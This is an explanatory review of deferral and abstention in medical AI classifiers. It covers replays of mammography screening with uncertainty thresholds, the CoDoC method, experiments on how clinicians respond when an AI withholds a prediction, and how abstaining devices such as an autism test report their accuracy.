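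Two models given the same facts may also defer different patients. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) showed Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT 5.6 Terra 50 synthetic cases, each at four levels of completeness. Each model could diagnose, ask for one more fact or defer to a clinician. In 137 of the 200 resulting versions, the three models did not all choose the same action. When they had all the facts, Gemini gave a diagnosis in 92% of cases, while Qwen still asked for more information in half of them. A hospital's deferral rate could therefore change as soon as it switches language models.

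### What a check on local data would reveal

A hospital can find a shift in the scores within weeks by comparing its deferral rate and entropy distribution with the developer's figures. To find diagnoses the classifier missed with confidence, the hospital also has to confirm the diagnosis for some patients the classifier labeled with confidence.

The sample size needed to find errors depends on how common they are. In the endoscopy test, about 15% of the most confident predictions were wrong after the change in resolution. A random sample of 30 of these predictions would include at least one error 99% of the time. In the hypothetical screening programme, only 10 of the 8,830 people who score below 0.3 have the disease. The programme would have to follow up about 2,300 of the 8,830 for a 95% chance of finding at least one missed case.

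A hospital can test a classifier on a rare disease much faster by starting with past patients who are known to have had it. In the example with four scores, running the classifier on the 50 ill patients would show that 32 of them get a confident negative call. The hospital should do this separately for each condition and each important group of patients, although this is again harder for small groups. If a group makes up 10% of patients and 2% of that group have the disease, the hospital needs the records of about 15,000 patients to find 30 cases.

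A language model needs a different check, which uses few patients. Staff can delete the decisive finding from some local cases, or attach the wrong image, and count how often the model still gives a diagnosis. Clinicians have to judge which altered cases can still be answered.

None of these checks works if the hospital confirms diagnoses only for the patients the classifier defers. Hospitals naturally tend to do this because those patients see a clinician anyway, but the data then exclude every case the classifier confidently missed.

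## Screening and hospital records replayed with deferral

Benchmark tests usually stop at the cases a classifier decides itself. A replay also includes the deferred cases, by using decisions that clinicians made in the past without the AI. It needs an archive in which every case has a recorded human decision and a later diagnosis, and it has four steps:

1. Run the AI on every past case.
2. Where the AI is confident, use its decision.
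3. Where it is not, use the clinician's original decision.
4. Compare all these decisions with the diagnoses to calculate system performance.

A replay uses the actual human decision on each deferred case, so there is no need to assume that clinicians are equally accurate on easy and hard cases. The EMBED recalculation by Mastrianni and colleagues was a replay in which the AI could only rule cancer out. Several larger studies also let the AI recall women for further tests.

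### Dutch mammograms and an uncertainty threshold

Verboom, Kroes and colleagues (2025), in *AI Should Read Mammograms Only When Confident*, replayed 41,469 mammograms taken at a screening unit in Utrecht from 2003 to 2018. The data include 332 cancers detected by screening and 34 interval cancers. Two radiologists had read each mammogram, with arbitration when they disagreed.

*AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* describes an AI that finds suspicious regions, estimates the probability of cancer in each and combines the results into a score from 1 to 100. The study tested eight uncertainty measures. Some were based on Monte Carlo dropout and others on the probability itself, and each covered either the most suspicious region or all regions.

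The strategy needs two thresholds. If the uncertainty is above the first, two radiologists read the mammogram, whatever its cancer score. Otherwise the AI decides alone, recalling the woman if her cancer score is above the second threshold and clearing her if it is not. The team set both thresholds using data from half of the women, choosing the pair that sent the fewest mammograms to radiologists while detecting at least as many cancers as double reading and recalling no more women. It then tested that pair on the other half.

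Three of the eight measures allowed the AI to take over some of the reading without worse results. The best was the entropy of the average probability for the most suspicious region.

| Strategy | Mammograms read by radiologists | Recalls per 1,000 | Cancers detected per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading | 100% | 23.9 | 6.7 |
| AI with deferral | 61.9% | 23.7 | 6.6 |
| AI alone | 0% | 52.8 | Set to be comparable |

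The 332 cancers would give a detection rate of 8.0 per 1,000, so the count and the rates must use different definitions.

Deferral matched double reading even though the AI was less sensitive on its own. At the radiologists' specificity, the AI had a sensitivity of 61.6%, compared with 72.3% for double reading, according to AJMC's *AI Assisted Mammogram Readings Reduce Radiologist Workload Maintain Performance*. But its AUC was 0.96 on the mammograms it was certain about and 0.87 on the rest. Among the women whose cancer was detected at screening, the AI confidently cleared only one. She had ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts, and the first of her two radiologists had also missed it.

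Verboom and colleagues also tried a simpler rule that ignored uncertainty and sent radiologists only the mammograms with the highest cancer scores. To keep detection and recall similar to double reading, radiologists had to read 91.1% of mammograms. Part of this difference arises because the AI can only clear women under the simpler rule, so it can't make up for a cancer it misses by finding another. A fairer comparison would be a rule that defers mammograms with cancer scores between two thresholds. The best-performing uncertainty measure already resembles such a rule, because the entropy of a single probability is highest at 50%.

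Radiologists would read 38% fewer mammograms, but their reading time would probably fall by less. Women with dense breasts were more likely to have an uncertain result, and Verboom told Allegretto, in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, that radiologists made more mistakes on the uncertain examinations. Most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, but the AI alone would make 19% of the recalls. In RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), Verboom suggests that radiologists could also review the AI's recalls. That would add only about 4.5 readings per 1,000 women.

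All the mammograms came from one unit and one make of X-ray machine. The second half of the data therefore tests whether the thresholds work for other women, but not whether they would still work after a change of machine or software.

### Sixteen pairs of thresholds on German mammograms

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) is the most useful replay for judging how results depend on the threshold. Its classifier comes from Vara, a German company that also funded the study. The classifier defers cases whose scores fall within a band, ruling out those below it and ruling in those above it. The researchers developed it at six German screening sites. They tested it on 21,667 mammograms from other women at those sites and on 82,851 from two new sites, using weights to correct for the extra cancers in the samples.

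They set the thresholds on separate validation data. A lower threshold of 97% means 97% of the cancers in those data scored above it. An upper threshold of 98% means 98% of the healthy women scored below it. The table gives seven of the 16 pairs, with results from the two new sites.

| Lower threshold | Upper threshold | Cleared by AI | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist, no AI | | 0% | 87.2% | 93.4% |
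| AI alone, one threshold | | 91.3% | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| 95% | 98% | 73.8% | 88.3% | 95.2% |
| 97% | 98% | 63.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
| 98% | 98% | 53.1% | 90.7% | 93.7% |
| 99% | 98% | 44.5% | 91.0% | 93.3% |
| 97% | 99% | 63.0% | 88.4% | 95.0% |
| 97% | 97% | 63.0% | 90.6% | 93.7% |
| 97% | 95% | 63.0% | 92.1% | 92.1% |

The researchers chose the pair of 97% and 98% on the validation data. At the new sites, this pair raised sensitivity by 2.6 percentage points and specificity by 1.0 percentage point compared with one radiologist. Five of the 16 pairs significantly improved both measures in both test sets.

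The choice of lower threshold affected the combination of AI and radiologists much less than it would affect the AI alone. Moving this threshold from 99% to 95% raises the share of women the AI clears from 45% to 74%. If the AI worked alone and recalled everyone above the threshold, its specificity would change by about 29 points and its sensitivity by about 4. With radiologists deciding the middle cases, specificity changed by 1.9 points and sensitivity by 2.7.

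These figures also suggest that radiologists had detected roughly two thirds of the cancers near the lower threshold, compared with 87% of all cancers. The change takes about 4% of the cancers out of their queue and lowers sensitivity by 2.7 points. The EMBED data showed a similar gap.

Nobody would run an AI alone at such low thresholds, so a fairer test keeps the thresholds fixed and changes the data. The next table shows how many percentage points each arrangement scored above or below a single radiologist.

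| Data | AI alone, sensitivity | AI alone, specificity | Combination, sensitivity | Combination, specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 0 | −4.5 | +3.6 | +0.4 |
| Same sites, other women | −1.5 | −3.9 | +4.0 | +0.5 |
| New sites | −2.6 | −2.0 | +2.6 | +1.0 |

Across the three datasets, the AI's difference from the radiologist varied by 2.6 points for sensitivity and 2.5 for specificity, compared with 1.4 and 0.6 for the combination. Some of that stability comes from giving radiologists about 36% of the decisions. If the AI had referred the same share at random, the variation would have been about 1.7 and 1.6 points. The deferral band therefore seems to have made specificity steadier than random deferral would, but the evidence for sensitivity is weak because the 0.3-point difference is well within the margin of error.

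The AI alone was also less sensitive than radiologists in some groups of women when results were split by site or make of machine, while the combination was never significantly worse. But some threshold pairs gave mixed results. With both thresholds at 97%, for example, specificity was 0.5 percentage points lower than the radiologists' at the original sites and 0.3 points higher at the new ones.

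A rule-out system offers less protection. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* replayed 122,969 Norwegian examinations that an AI had scored from 1 to 10. Double reading had recalled 3.2% of women and detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000. If the AI cleared everyone with scores of 1 to 5, recalls would fall to 2.6% and detected cancers to 6.0 per 1,000. If it cleared everyone with scores of 1 to 9, recalls would fall to 1.2% and detected cancers to 5.3 per 1,000.

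The AI misses eight times as many of these cancers at the second threshold as at the first. Double reading found all screen-detected cancers, by definition, so each one that the AI clears is a lost detection. In the earlier formula for a rule-out system, h × f1(a), h is therefore 1, and the threshold affects detection of these cancers exactly as much as it would with the AI alone.

### How CoDoC learns when to defer

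Leibig and colleagues chose their thresholds by testing pairs of them on past cases. When the data contain few cancers, many pairs can give the same result on past cases but different results on new ones. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) introduced CoDoC to address this problem. For each past case, CoDoC needs only the AI's score, the clinician's decision and the confirmed diagnosis, so a hospital can add it to a purchased product without access to its inner workings.

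CoDoC compares the AI's decision at each score with clinicians' decisions about past patients with similar scores. Suppose the AI classifies patients who score about 0.6 as positive, and that among past patients with similar scores, clinicians cleared 90 of 100 healthy people and missed 5 of 20 ill people. Deferring to clinicians at that score would then avoid 90 false alarms but miss 5 cases of disease, which is worthwhile if a missed case is less than 18 times as bad as a false alarm.

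In the notation used earlier, f1 and f0 are the densities of ill and healthy patients' scores, h is the share of ill patients clinicians detect, and s is the share of healthy patients they clear. All four can vary with the score z. If sensitivity has a weight of λ and specificity a weight of 1 − λ, the advantage of deferral is:

where the AI's call is positive: (1 − λ) × s × f0 − λ × (1 − h) × f1

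where the AI's call is negative: λ × h × f1 − (1 − λ) × (1 − s) × f0

CoDoC defers wherever the advantage of deferral is above zero. It first smooths the estimated distributions so that one unusual patient cannot move an edge of the deferral region very far. On large datasets, this method gave almost the same results as trying pairs of thresholds. It did better than trying pairs on mammograms from New York University, where only 26 cancers were available for tuning.

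The main test used mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months.

| Arrangement | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First reader | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC with first reader, favouring sensitivity | 72.6% | 91.8% |
| CoDoC with first reader, favouring specificity | 64.4% | 96.5% |
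| CoDoC with double reading, favouring sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with double reading, favouring specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

With the last arrangement, human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. Dvijotham and colleagues report a 25% reduction in false positives, although the specificities in the table imply about 20%.

They also say that CoDoC with one reader was more accurate than double reading, with 15% of a single reader's workload. The table does not clearly support this. The version with that workload missed about 13 more of the 414 cancers than double reading did. Its sensitivity was 3.2 points lower and its specificity 0.4 points higher. The study's test for "non-inferior" results allowed a loss of up to five points.

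We can learn little about threshold dependence from CoDoC's results at several operating points, because the researchers tuned a separate deferral rule for each one. The same is true of their test at an American screening centre, where the AI had not been trained on the local population. The AI alone did slightly worse than the radiologists there, with a sensitivity of 48.3% and a specificity of 86.3%, compared with 50.0% and 88.0%. After tuning on local examinations that included 139 cancers, CoDoC could match the radiologists' sensitivity with a specificity of 91.2%. A hospital can therefore improve results by adjusting deferral to its own data, but the test does not show that thresholds from elsewhere would have worked.

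Dvijotham and colleagues replayed chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka through five commercial systems used to decide who needs a laboratory test for tuberculosis. Deferral with CoDoC raised the specificity of three systems by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points without a meaningful loss of sensitivity. It did not clearly improve the two most accurate systems, which were both much better than the radiologists.

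To test whether a better deferral rule could have helped those two, the researchers allowed up to ten deferral ranges and tuned them directly on the test data. Even with this advantage, the results were hardly better than the AI alone. A hospital could run the same check on its own records before paying clinicians to read deferred cases. Deferral also did not even out the differences between products. Specificity varied by 6.6 points across the five systems alone and by 7.5 points with CoDoC.

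*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) adds a third option. The model can let the AI decide, send the case to an unaided clinician, or send it to a clinician who also sees the AI's advice. Ordinary records are not enough to replay the third option, because clinicians might have decided differently if they had seen the advice.

### The clinician's skill and the best deferral rate

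Suppose an AI sorts 500 patients into five equal groups, from most to least certain, and makes 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40 errors in them. An expert would make 4, 6, 9, 14 and 25 errors in the same groups, and a less experienced doctor 10, 12, 15, 22 and 35. The table shows the total errors when the AI defers the least certain groups first.

| Share deferred | Errors with the expert | Errors with the less experienced doctor |
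|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77 | 77 |
| 20% | 62 | 72 |
| 40% | 56 | 74 |
| 60% | 55 | 79 |
| 80% | 56 | 86 |
| 100% | 58 | 94 |

The best deferral rate is 60% when the AI defers to the expert and 20% when it defers to the less experienced doctor. With the expert, performance changes little once the rate reaches 40%, but a hospital that sent 60% of patients to the less experienced doctor would do worse than the AI alone.

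In *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, Konuk, Welch and colleagues drew such curves for ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients at 20 centres in eight countries. About 14 of the 66 doctors had assessed each examination, so the researchers could compare doctors of different skill on the same patients.

At its best deferral rate, every combination of doctors and AI did better than either alone. Deferring more cases to humans than that made results worse. The best rate depended on the AI's training method. For ordinary test patients, it was about 40% for one method and 5% for another. On images from unfamiliar hospitals or ultrasound machines, the systems needed more human assessments to do well.

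Konuk and colleagues also tested an arrangement in which a non-expert doctor and the AI both assess each patient, and an expert makes the decision when they disagree or the AI abstains. The results then varied less with coverage and between AI models, as one would expect with more doctors involved, but this arrangement takes more of their time.

The reported gains are best cases, because the researchers chose the uncertainty measure and deferral rate that gave the best results. The ordinary test set had only 278 patients, so their best result could partly reflect luck. The researchers warn that a threshold chosen on validation data may not suit a new hospital.

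Leaving most decisions to clinicians limits the benefit when the AI is better than they are. *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* reverses the usual deferral by replacing the radiologist's opinion with the AI's only where the radiologist is uncertain. This raised the AUC from 0.830 to 0.843, but the AI alone reached 0.859.

### When the deferred work is clerical

Researchers at Stanford Hospital used models with deferral to extract facts from pathology reports for medical research. The models counted words and phrases to determine, for example, whether a patient had glioblastoma, a type of brain cancer. If a model's confidence was low, a person read the report.

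To set the two thresholds, the researchers asked clinicians and record reviewers how many reports they would read to avoid one error. The average answers were 13.5 reports for a false positive and 8 for a false negative. With calibrated probabilities, Chow's rule would turn these answers into a deferral band from 0.125 to 0.926.

The glioblastoma model deferred 43% of reports, and its specificity on the rest was 96%, compared with 79% for a single threshold applied to all reports. The total cost, including manual reading, fell by 51%. For three facts about rectal cancer surgery, the models deferred 5% to 10% of reports, and costs fell by 16% to 41%.

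Deferral is easier here than in diagnosis because the answer is usually in the report, where a trained reader can find it, and a delay holds up research instead of treatment. The calculation assumes that manual reading is always right, but the researchers found that some of the models' apparent errors were mistakes by the human reviewers.

### How far old decisions can stand in for new ones

Like the EMBED recalculation, these replays assume that radiologists would keep the same thresholds if the AI removed part of their work. This assumption is least plausible for a strict rule-out system. If Norwegian radiologists read only the mammograms with a score of 10, about a tenth of the total, roughly one in 20 would show a detectable cancer, compared with one in 160 when they read all of them.

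Deferring only the cases between two thresholds changes the proportion of cancers less, because the AI also handles the clearest cancers. In the Dutch replay, cancer was present in 8.6 per 1,000 of the deferred examinations and 9.8 per 1,000 of the others. But radiologists would see fewer obvious cancers, and old records can't show how that would affect their attention. Fatigue could also affect their accuracy. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) includes fatigue in the deferral problem, whereas a replay assumes each reader's accuracy stays at its past level.

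Leibig and colleagues also assumed that radiologists would accept every confident AI decision. When German screening sites later used a similar system, radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 cancer warnings they saw, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Rejecting a warning can prevent a false alarm, but it can also miss a cancer that was counted as found in the replay.

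Some replays leave out human decisions. *Does Image Disagreement Help Decide Which Breast Ultrasound Predictions to Defer?* (2026) fixed its deferral cut-off in advance and measured only which cases the classifier kept. The classifier deferred a larger share of malignant cases than of benign ones, which could make clinicians' review more productive. However, one version kept 46 false negatives. The study also could not calculate system performance because it lacked clinicians' decisions on the deferred cases.

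Sensitivity depends heavily on which cancers are counted. Leibig and colleagues included only cancers that screening had detected, so double reading would have a sensitivity of 100% by definition. It was 72% in the Dutch data, which also include cancers diagnosed within two years, and 68% in the British data, with 39 months of follow-up. A second reader had therefore already caught the extra cancers that Leibig and colleagues' system found. Their result supports saving some of the readings, but it is not evidence that deferral finds cancers that double reading misses.

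Including later cancers can overstate detection. If the AI flags an old mammogram from a woman who developed cancer two years later, a replay may count the cancer as detected, although further tests at the time might have found nothing. The Norwegian replay gives a range instead. With scores of 1 to 5 cleared, detection would be 6.0 cancers per 1,000 if no interval cancers were caught earlier, and up to 6.3 if screening caught all those the strategy selected for consensus discussion.

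## Experiments on what clinicians do when the AI abstains

Measuring how an AI's abstention affects clinicians' judgment requires an experiment, because replays rely on decisions that clinicians made without AI. A clinician who receives a deferred case knows that a program has assessed the patient and given no answer, and may judge the case differently as a result.

### Patients with one prediction withheld

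The most direct test, first published in 2025, involved 259 clinicians in nine US states, almost all of whom practised hospital medicine. They read online descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including the history, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged the likelihood of three possible causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). A patient could have any combination of these, or none. The clinicians also chose treatments. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's full record to establish the correct diagnoses.

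An AI model scored each of 45 patients for three conditions, making 135 predictions. The researchers used the known answers to pick out 28 predictions with an average accuracy of 10%, and had the AI abstain on these. No real uncertainty score would find errors this well, but this method means the results depend on how clinicians react to abstention and not on the quality of such a score.

Each clinician assessed three patients without AI, then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the predictions. The other 134 used a version that withheld the bad predictions and displayed a message that it was deferring to the clinician. The table covers only decisions about the 28 bad predictions, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the results without AI.

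| Measure | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | AI abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 63% (49–76) | 53% (39–67)* | 62% (47–74) |
| Missed diagnoses | 39% (30–48) | 44% (35–54) | 46% (37–56) |
| False-positive diagnoses | 28% (14–47) | 44% (25–65)* | 21% (10–39) |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% (47–75) | 50% (36–65)* | 55% (40–69) |
| Missed treatments | 31% (22–42) | 41% (31–53)* | 42% (31–53)* |
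| Unneeded treatments | 40% (18–67) | 55% (28–79)* | 41% (19–68) |

Another analysis of the same experiment found the same pattern, with diagnostic accuracy at 66% without AI, 56% when the AI was wrong and 64% when it abstained.

The harm from wrong predictions is well established and is an example of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when it is wrong. Abstention appears to undo most of this harm for diagnosis but less than half of it for treatment. However, the researchers compared each AI condition only with having no AI, so they did not directly test whether abstaining was better than showing the wrong prediction.

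Clinicians also missed more treatments when the AI abstained than when they had no AI (42% versus 31%), a statistically significant difference. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, but that difference could be due to chance. Diagnostic accuracy, the prespecified primary outcome, hardly changed. The evidence that abstention leads to undertreatment therefore comes from a secondary outcome, and another experiment would need to confirm it.

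Clinicians still benefited from the predictions they saw when the AI abstained on others. On the 107 predictions, most of which were right, their diagnostic accuracy rose from 80% without AI to 86% in both groups.

### Why clinicians may have missed more

One possible reason is that clinicians took a deferral as a sign that the patient did not have the condition. The researchers tried to prevent this by requiring clinicians in the abstention group to confirm, before continuing, that a deferral meant the patient might or might not have the condition and that they should make their own assessment. This makes a simple misunderstanding less likely, but clinicians could have understood the message and still been influenced by it.

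Another possible reason is availability bias, the tendency to judge something as more likely if it comes to mind easily. The AI rarely withheld all its predictions for a patient. The 28 bad predictions were for 23 patients, and clinicians still saw 41 other predictions for those patients. A clinician who has just read a high score for heart failure may give less thought to pneumonia.

Both explanations predict that clinicians will overlook the condition with no score, so the experiment cannot show which is right. Having the AI abstain on all three conditions for some patients would help. If clinicians still missed more disease, competing suggestions could not be the cause.

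For diagnosis, sensitivity fell by seven percentage points after the AI abstained, and specificity rose by seven. This would happen if clinicians distinguished ill from healthy patients as well as before but required stronger evidence to diagnose a condition. For treatment, sensitivity fell by 11 points while specificity stayed about the same, so requiring stronger evidence cannot be the whole explanation. The confidence intervals are wide, so other patterns are possible.

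The clinicians all assessed the patients without AI first, so practice or tiredness could also explain part of the change from no AI to abstention. They rated the cases as slightly harder when the AI abstained (1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 1.17 without AI), which could be a reaction to the deferral message or another effect of the order.

### What the deferral message contains

A hospital can choose what to tell the clinician along with a deferred case. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested four versions of the message on 198 members of the public. Participants decided whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras contained an animal. An AI had deferred on all 80 photographs, which were chosen so that its underlying prediction was right for half of them. Each participant saw 20 photographs with each message.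 The published averages imply the two approximate figures in the table.

| Message | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The AI deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's prediction | about 56.5% |
| The AI deferred, and its prediction | about 59% |

In a study by Bondi and colleagues, telling people that the AI had deferred made them more accurate, perhaps because they expected a difficult image and looked harder. Showing them the AI's prediction made them less accurate overall. Compared with no message, a correct prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points, and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7 points. The researchers attribute the larger drop to how often people already agreed with the AI. Without any message, people's answers matched 70% of its correct predictions but only 45% of its wrong ones, so seeing a wrong prediction could change more answers.

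The participants also tended to make the same mistakes as the AI. Without seeing its prediction, they correctly classified 66% of the photographs it got right and 51% of those it got wrong, the latter no better than guessing. A system that deferred exactly the photographs the AI got wrong would have gained little from these reviewers.

The benefit of the deferral notice seems to conflict with the extra missed treatments in the respiratory failure experiment, but the wildlife task had only one question per image, so a deferral left no other prediction to distract the participant. Bondi and colleagues also doubt that their specific results would hold for other data or for people with more expertise.

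Some researchers want the AI to give clinicians more information when it abstains. Strong, Men and Noble (2025) call this "guided deferral" in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*. Their language model reads written reports of spinal MRI scans and decides whether the spine is narrowed at a particular level. When its confidence is low, it passes the report to a person, along with its estimated probability of narrowing and the best reasons for and against the diagnosis.

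The test of the system used the 30 least certain of 540 predictions and 20 biomedical researchers who were not spine specialists. Participants first answered without help. If they agreed with the model, they moved on to the next report, and if they disagreed, they saw the guidance and could change their answer. All 20 participants became more accurate with guidance, and on average they were more accurate than the model alone. Whether they changed their answers also depended on whether the model was right, so they were not simply deferring to it.

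Guidance may bring back automation bias in the cases where the AI is least reliable. The pilot did not fully test this, because participants had to commit to an answer before they saw any guidance. A clinician who sees guidance from the start may never form an independent view. The design also hid cases where the participant and the model were both wrong, because their answers matched and the participant moved on. Being asked to reconsider may also have helped participants by itself, since it revealed that the model's answer differed from theirs. Strong and colleagues warn that clinicians using such a system would need education about anchoring (giving too much weight to the first suggestion) and confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes).

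A compromise is to give clinicians the AI's advice only where it is likely to help. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* tests a system that can send a case to a clinician with or without that advice. On Collab-CXR, a public set of chest X-rays with experts' readings, the system exceeded a baseline accuracy of 92.3%.

Showing an uncertainty score next to each prediction is a milder alternative to withholding the prediction. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts saw these scores while classifying images of blood cells. They still agreed with the model in 12 of the 30 responses where it was wrong. The study had too few participants to estimate this rate reliably, and it would need a comparison without the scores to show whether they reduced automation bias. The researchers then added explanations of why the model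 was uncertain. These made experts more confident in four cases where the prediction was wrong but had low uncertainty. In all four, the experts said the explanation matched their own reasons for doubt.

### When the queue contains an unusual mix of cases

Deferral also changes how common a disease is among the cases a clinician reads. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) ran three deferral methods on chest X-rays. About 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the methods deferred 10% of all images, they deferred 38% to 48% of those that showed a collapsed lung. If the condition was as common in the test images as in the training images, about 12% to 16% of the deferred images showed it.

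People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* describes it as a shift in the reader's own threshold. If so, readers should become more willing to report disease when a queue contains more of it. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* provides some evidence for this. Radiologists working without AI read a set of mammograms with many added cancers. Their sensitivity was much higher, and their specificity much lower, than that of the radiologists who had originally screened the same women.

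The mix of cases may not be the only cause, because the radiologists in the study did not see the women's earlier mammograms and their decisions had no consequences for anyone's care. AI support moved the results back towards those of ordinary screening. Sensitivity fell by 7%, specificity rose by 28%, and the average time for two readings fell from 21 to 13 seconds.

The opposite can also happen. Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 members of the public to sort 150 images of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth". An AI had deferred on all the images, but the proportion of smooth galaxies differed between groups, and nobody received feedback.

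| Smooth galaxies in the set | Accuracy on smooth galaxies | Accuracy on all images |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | 66% |
| 50% | 72% | 75% |
| 90% | 62% | 65% |

Participants were worst at recognising whichever type was most common, the opposite of what the prevalence effect predicts. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row. In the lopsided sets, the longer the run, the more likely participants were to be wrong when they switched to the other answer. This analysis was exploratory, and radiologists have a much better idea of how common a disease is than these participants had of how common each type of galaxy was.

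In screening, the two effects would probably both raise sensitivity and lower specificity. In the hypothetical screening programme, 2% of all participants are ill, compared with 6% of those in the deferral queue. Readers would see disease more often than they are used to, which should make them more likely to report it. But healthy people would still be the large majority, so a reader who expects a more even mix would also report disease too often. In the respiratory failure experiment, by contrast, abstention reduced sensitivity. These experiments do not show which influence would be stronger in a real queue.

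### How much stability survives

When the thresholds shift, sensitivity changes at the rate h × f1(a) + (1 − h) × f1(b), where h is the share of ill patients in the queue whom clinicians detect. If abstention lowers h, a deferral band stabilizes sensitivity less than old records would suggest.

As an illustration, the table applies the change measured in the respiratory failure experiment to the earlier example with normally distributed scores and a band from 0 to 2. Clinicians in the experiment gave 69% of needed treatments without AI and 58% when the AI abstained, a drop of 11 percentage points. The 79% row assumes the same drop for clinicians who would normally detect 90% of ill patients.

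| Arrangement | Overall sensitivity | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone, one threshold | 84% | 0.242 |
| Band, clinicians detect 90% | 93% | 0.088 |
| Band, clinicians detect 79% | 88% | 0.126 |
| Band, clinicians detect 69% | 83% | 0.161 |
| Band, clinicians detect 58% | 78% | 0.199 |

A hospital that relied on the 69% figure would expect the band to reduce the rate of change by 0.081. With the 58% figure, the reduction is 0.043, so the hospital gets slightly more than half of the stability it expected. That share is very uncertain, ranging from 100% to about 6% across the confidence interval for missed treatments after abstention (31% to 53%). Overall sensitivity is a bigger concern, because at 58% using the band identifies fewer ill patients than using the classifier alone.

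With the better clinicians, three quarters of the expected stability remains. However, the rate of 0.126 is the same as when the same share of patients is deferred at random, and the rate for random deferral does not depend on how many ill patients clinicians detect. Losing 11 points therefore removes the band's entire stability advantage over random deferral, although using the band still detects more disease than using the classifier alone.

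The formula also assumes that h, the clinicians' detection rate, stays the same when the scores shift. If 10% of patients are ill and the thresholds end up 0.3 too high, the share of ill patients in the queue rises from 10% to about 15%, and clinicians may read cases differently as a result. If they detect 90% of ill patients and that rate doesn't change, overall sensitivity falls by 3.1 points. A five-point rise in their detection rate would cancel almost all of that fall, and a five-point drop would nearly double it.

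### Written cases, low stakes and short exposure

In the respiratory failure experiment, clinicians decided from a written case and could not examine the patient, order another test or change the treatment the next day, so some of the treatments they missed might have been given after a brief delay in a real hospital. Wrong answers also harmed no one, which may have made participants less careful.

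Stakes affect how people use AI. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with access to AI became much more confident and much less accurate when they weren't paid for accuracy. When they were paid for it, they asked for the AI's advice less often, overrode it more often and gave more accurate answers. Automation bias may therefore be weaker in a hospital than in an online survey, although a small payment is a poor substitute for responsibility for a patient. Higher stakes might also change how clinicians respond to a deferral, for example by leading them to treat more patients as a precaution.

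Each clinician saw only six cases with AI, so the experiment measured a first reaction. Experience with decision support tools may reduce the harm from abstention. When the AI abstained, missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among the 181 clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice, compared with 2 points among the 78 who had. The researchers did not test this difference for significance, and the experienced group also included more physicians and older clinicians.

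Abstention may also affect how people treat later advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people eight financial decisions. For one group, the AI gave no advice on two decisions in the middle of the experiment. Both groups received good advice on the last two decisions. Among people who rated their own financial skills highly, those who had seen the AI abstain accepted this advice more often (53% versus 38%). Among the rest, acceptance was slightly lower after abstention (68% versus 73%), but this difference could be due to chance.

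If senior doctors react the same way, abstention could make them more willing to accept an AI's correct advice on other patients. But the group that always received advice also got two recommendations to switch options even if their first choice was already good. That may have irritated the confident participants, in which case abstention would not account for all of the difference.

Training could reduce some of these effects. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that most laboratory attempts to counter the prevalence effect failed. A short burst of practice on images with many targets and full feedback did seem to help, and some evidence suggests that this also works in airport security. A hospital could build similar practice from old deferred cases with confirmed diagnoses, including enough ill patients for clinicians to learn that a deferral does not mean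 the patient is healthy.

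## Devices that can return no result, and how their accuracy is counted

Some medical products already on sale can abstain, including an autism test, watches that record heart rhythm and systems that screen retinal photographs. How a study counts the cases left without an answer can change the sensitivity it reports by tens of percentage points.

### An autism test with two thresholds

Canvas Dx, prescription software from the American company Cognoa, helps doctors diagnose autism in children aged 18 months to six years whose development worries a parent or doctor. A parent answers a questionnaire and uploads two short home videos, trained analysts answer questions about the videos, and the child's doctor completes another questionnaire. An algorithm turns the answers into a score from 1 to 6. Innolitics' *Cognoa ASD Diagnosis Aid Validation Study*, which reproduces a summary by the US Food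 and Drug Administration (FDA), describes two preset thresholds. The software returns "positive" for a score above the upper threshold, "negative" for a score below the lower one, and "no result" for any other score.

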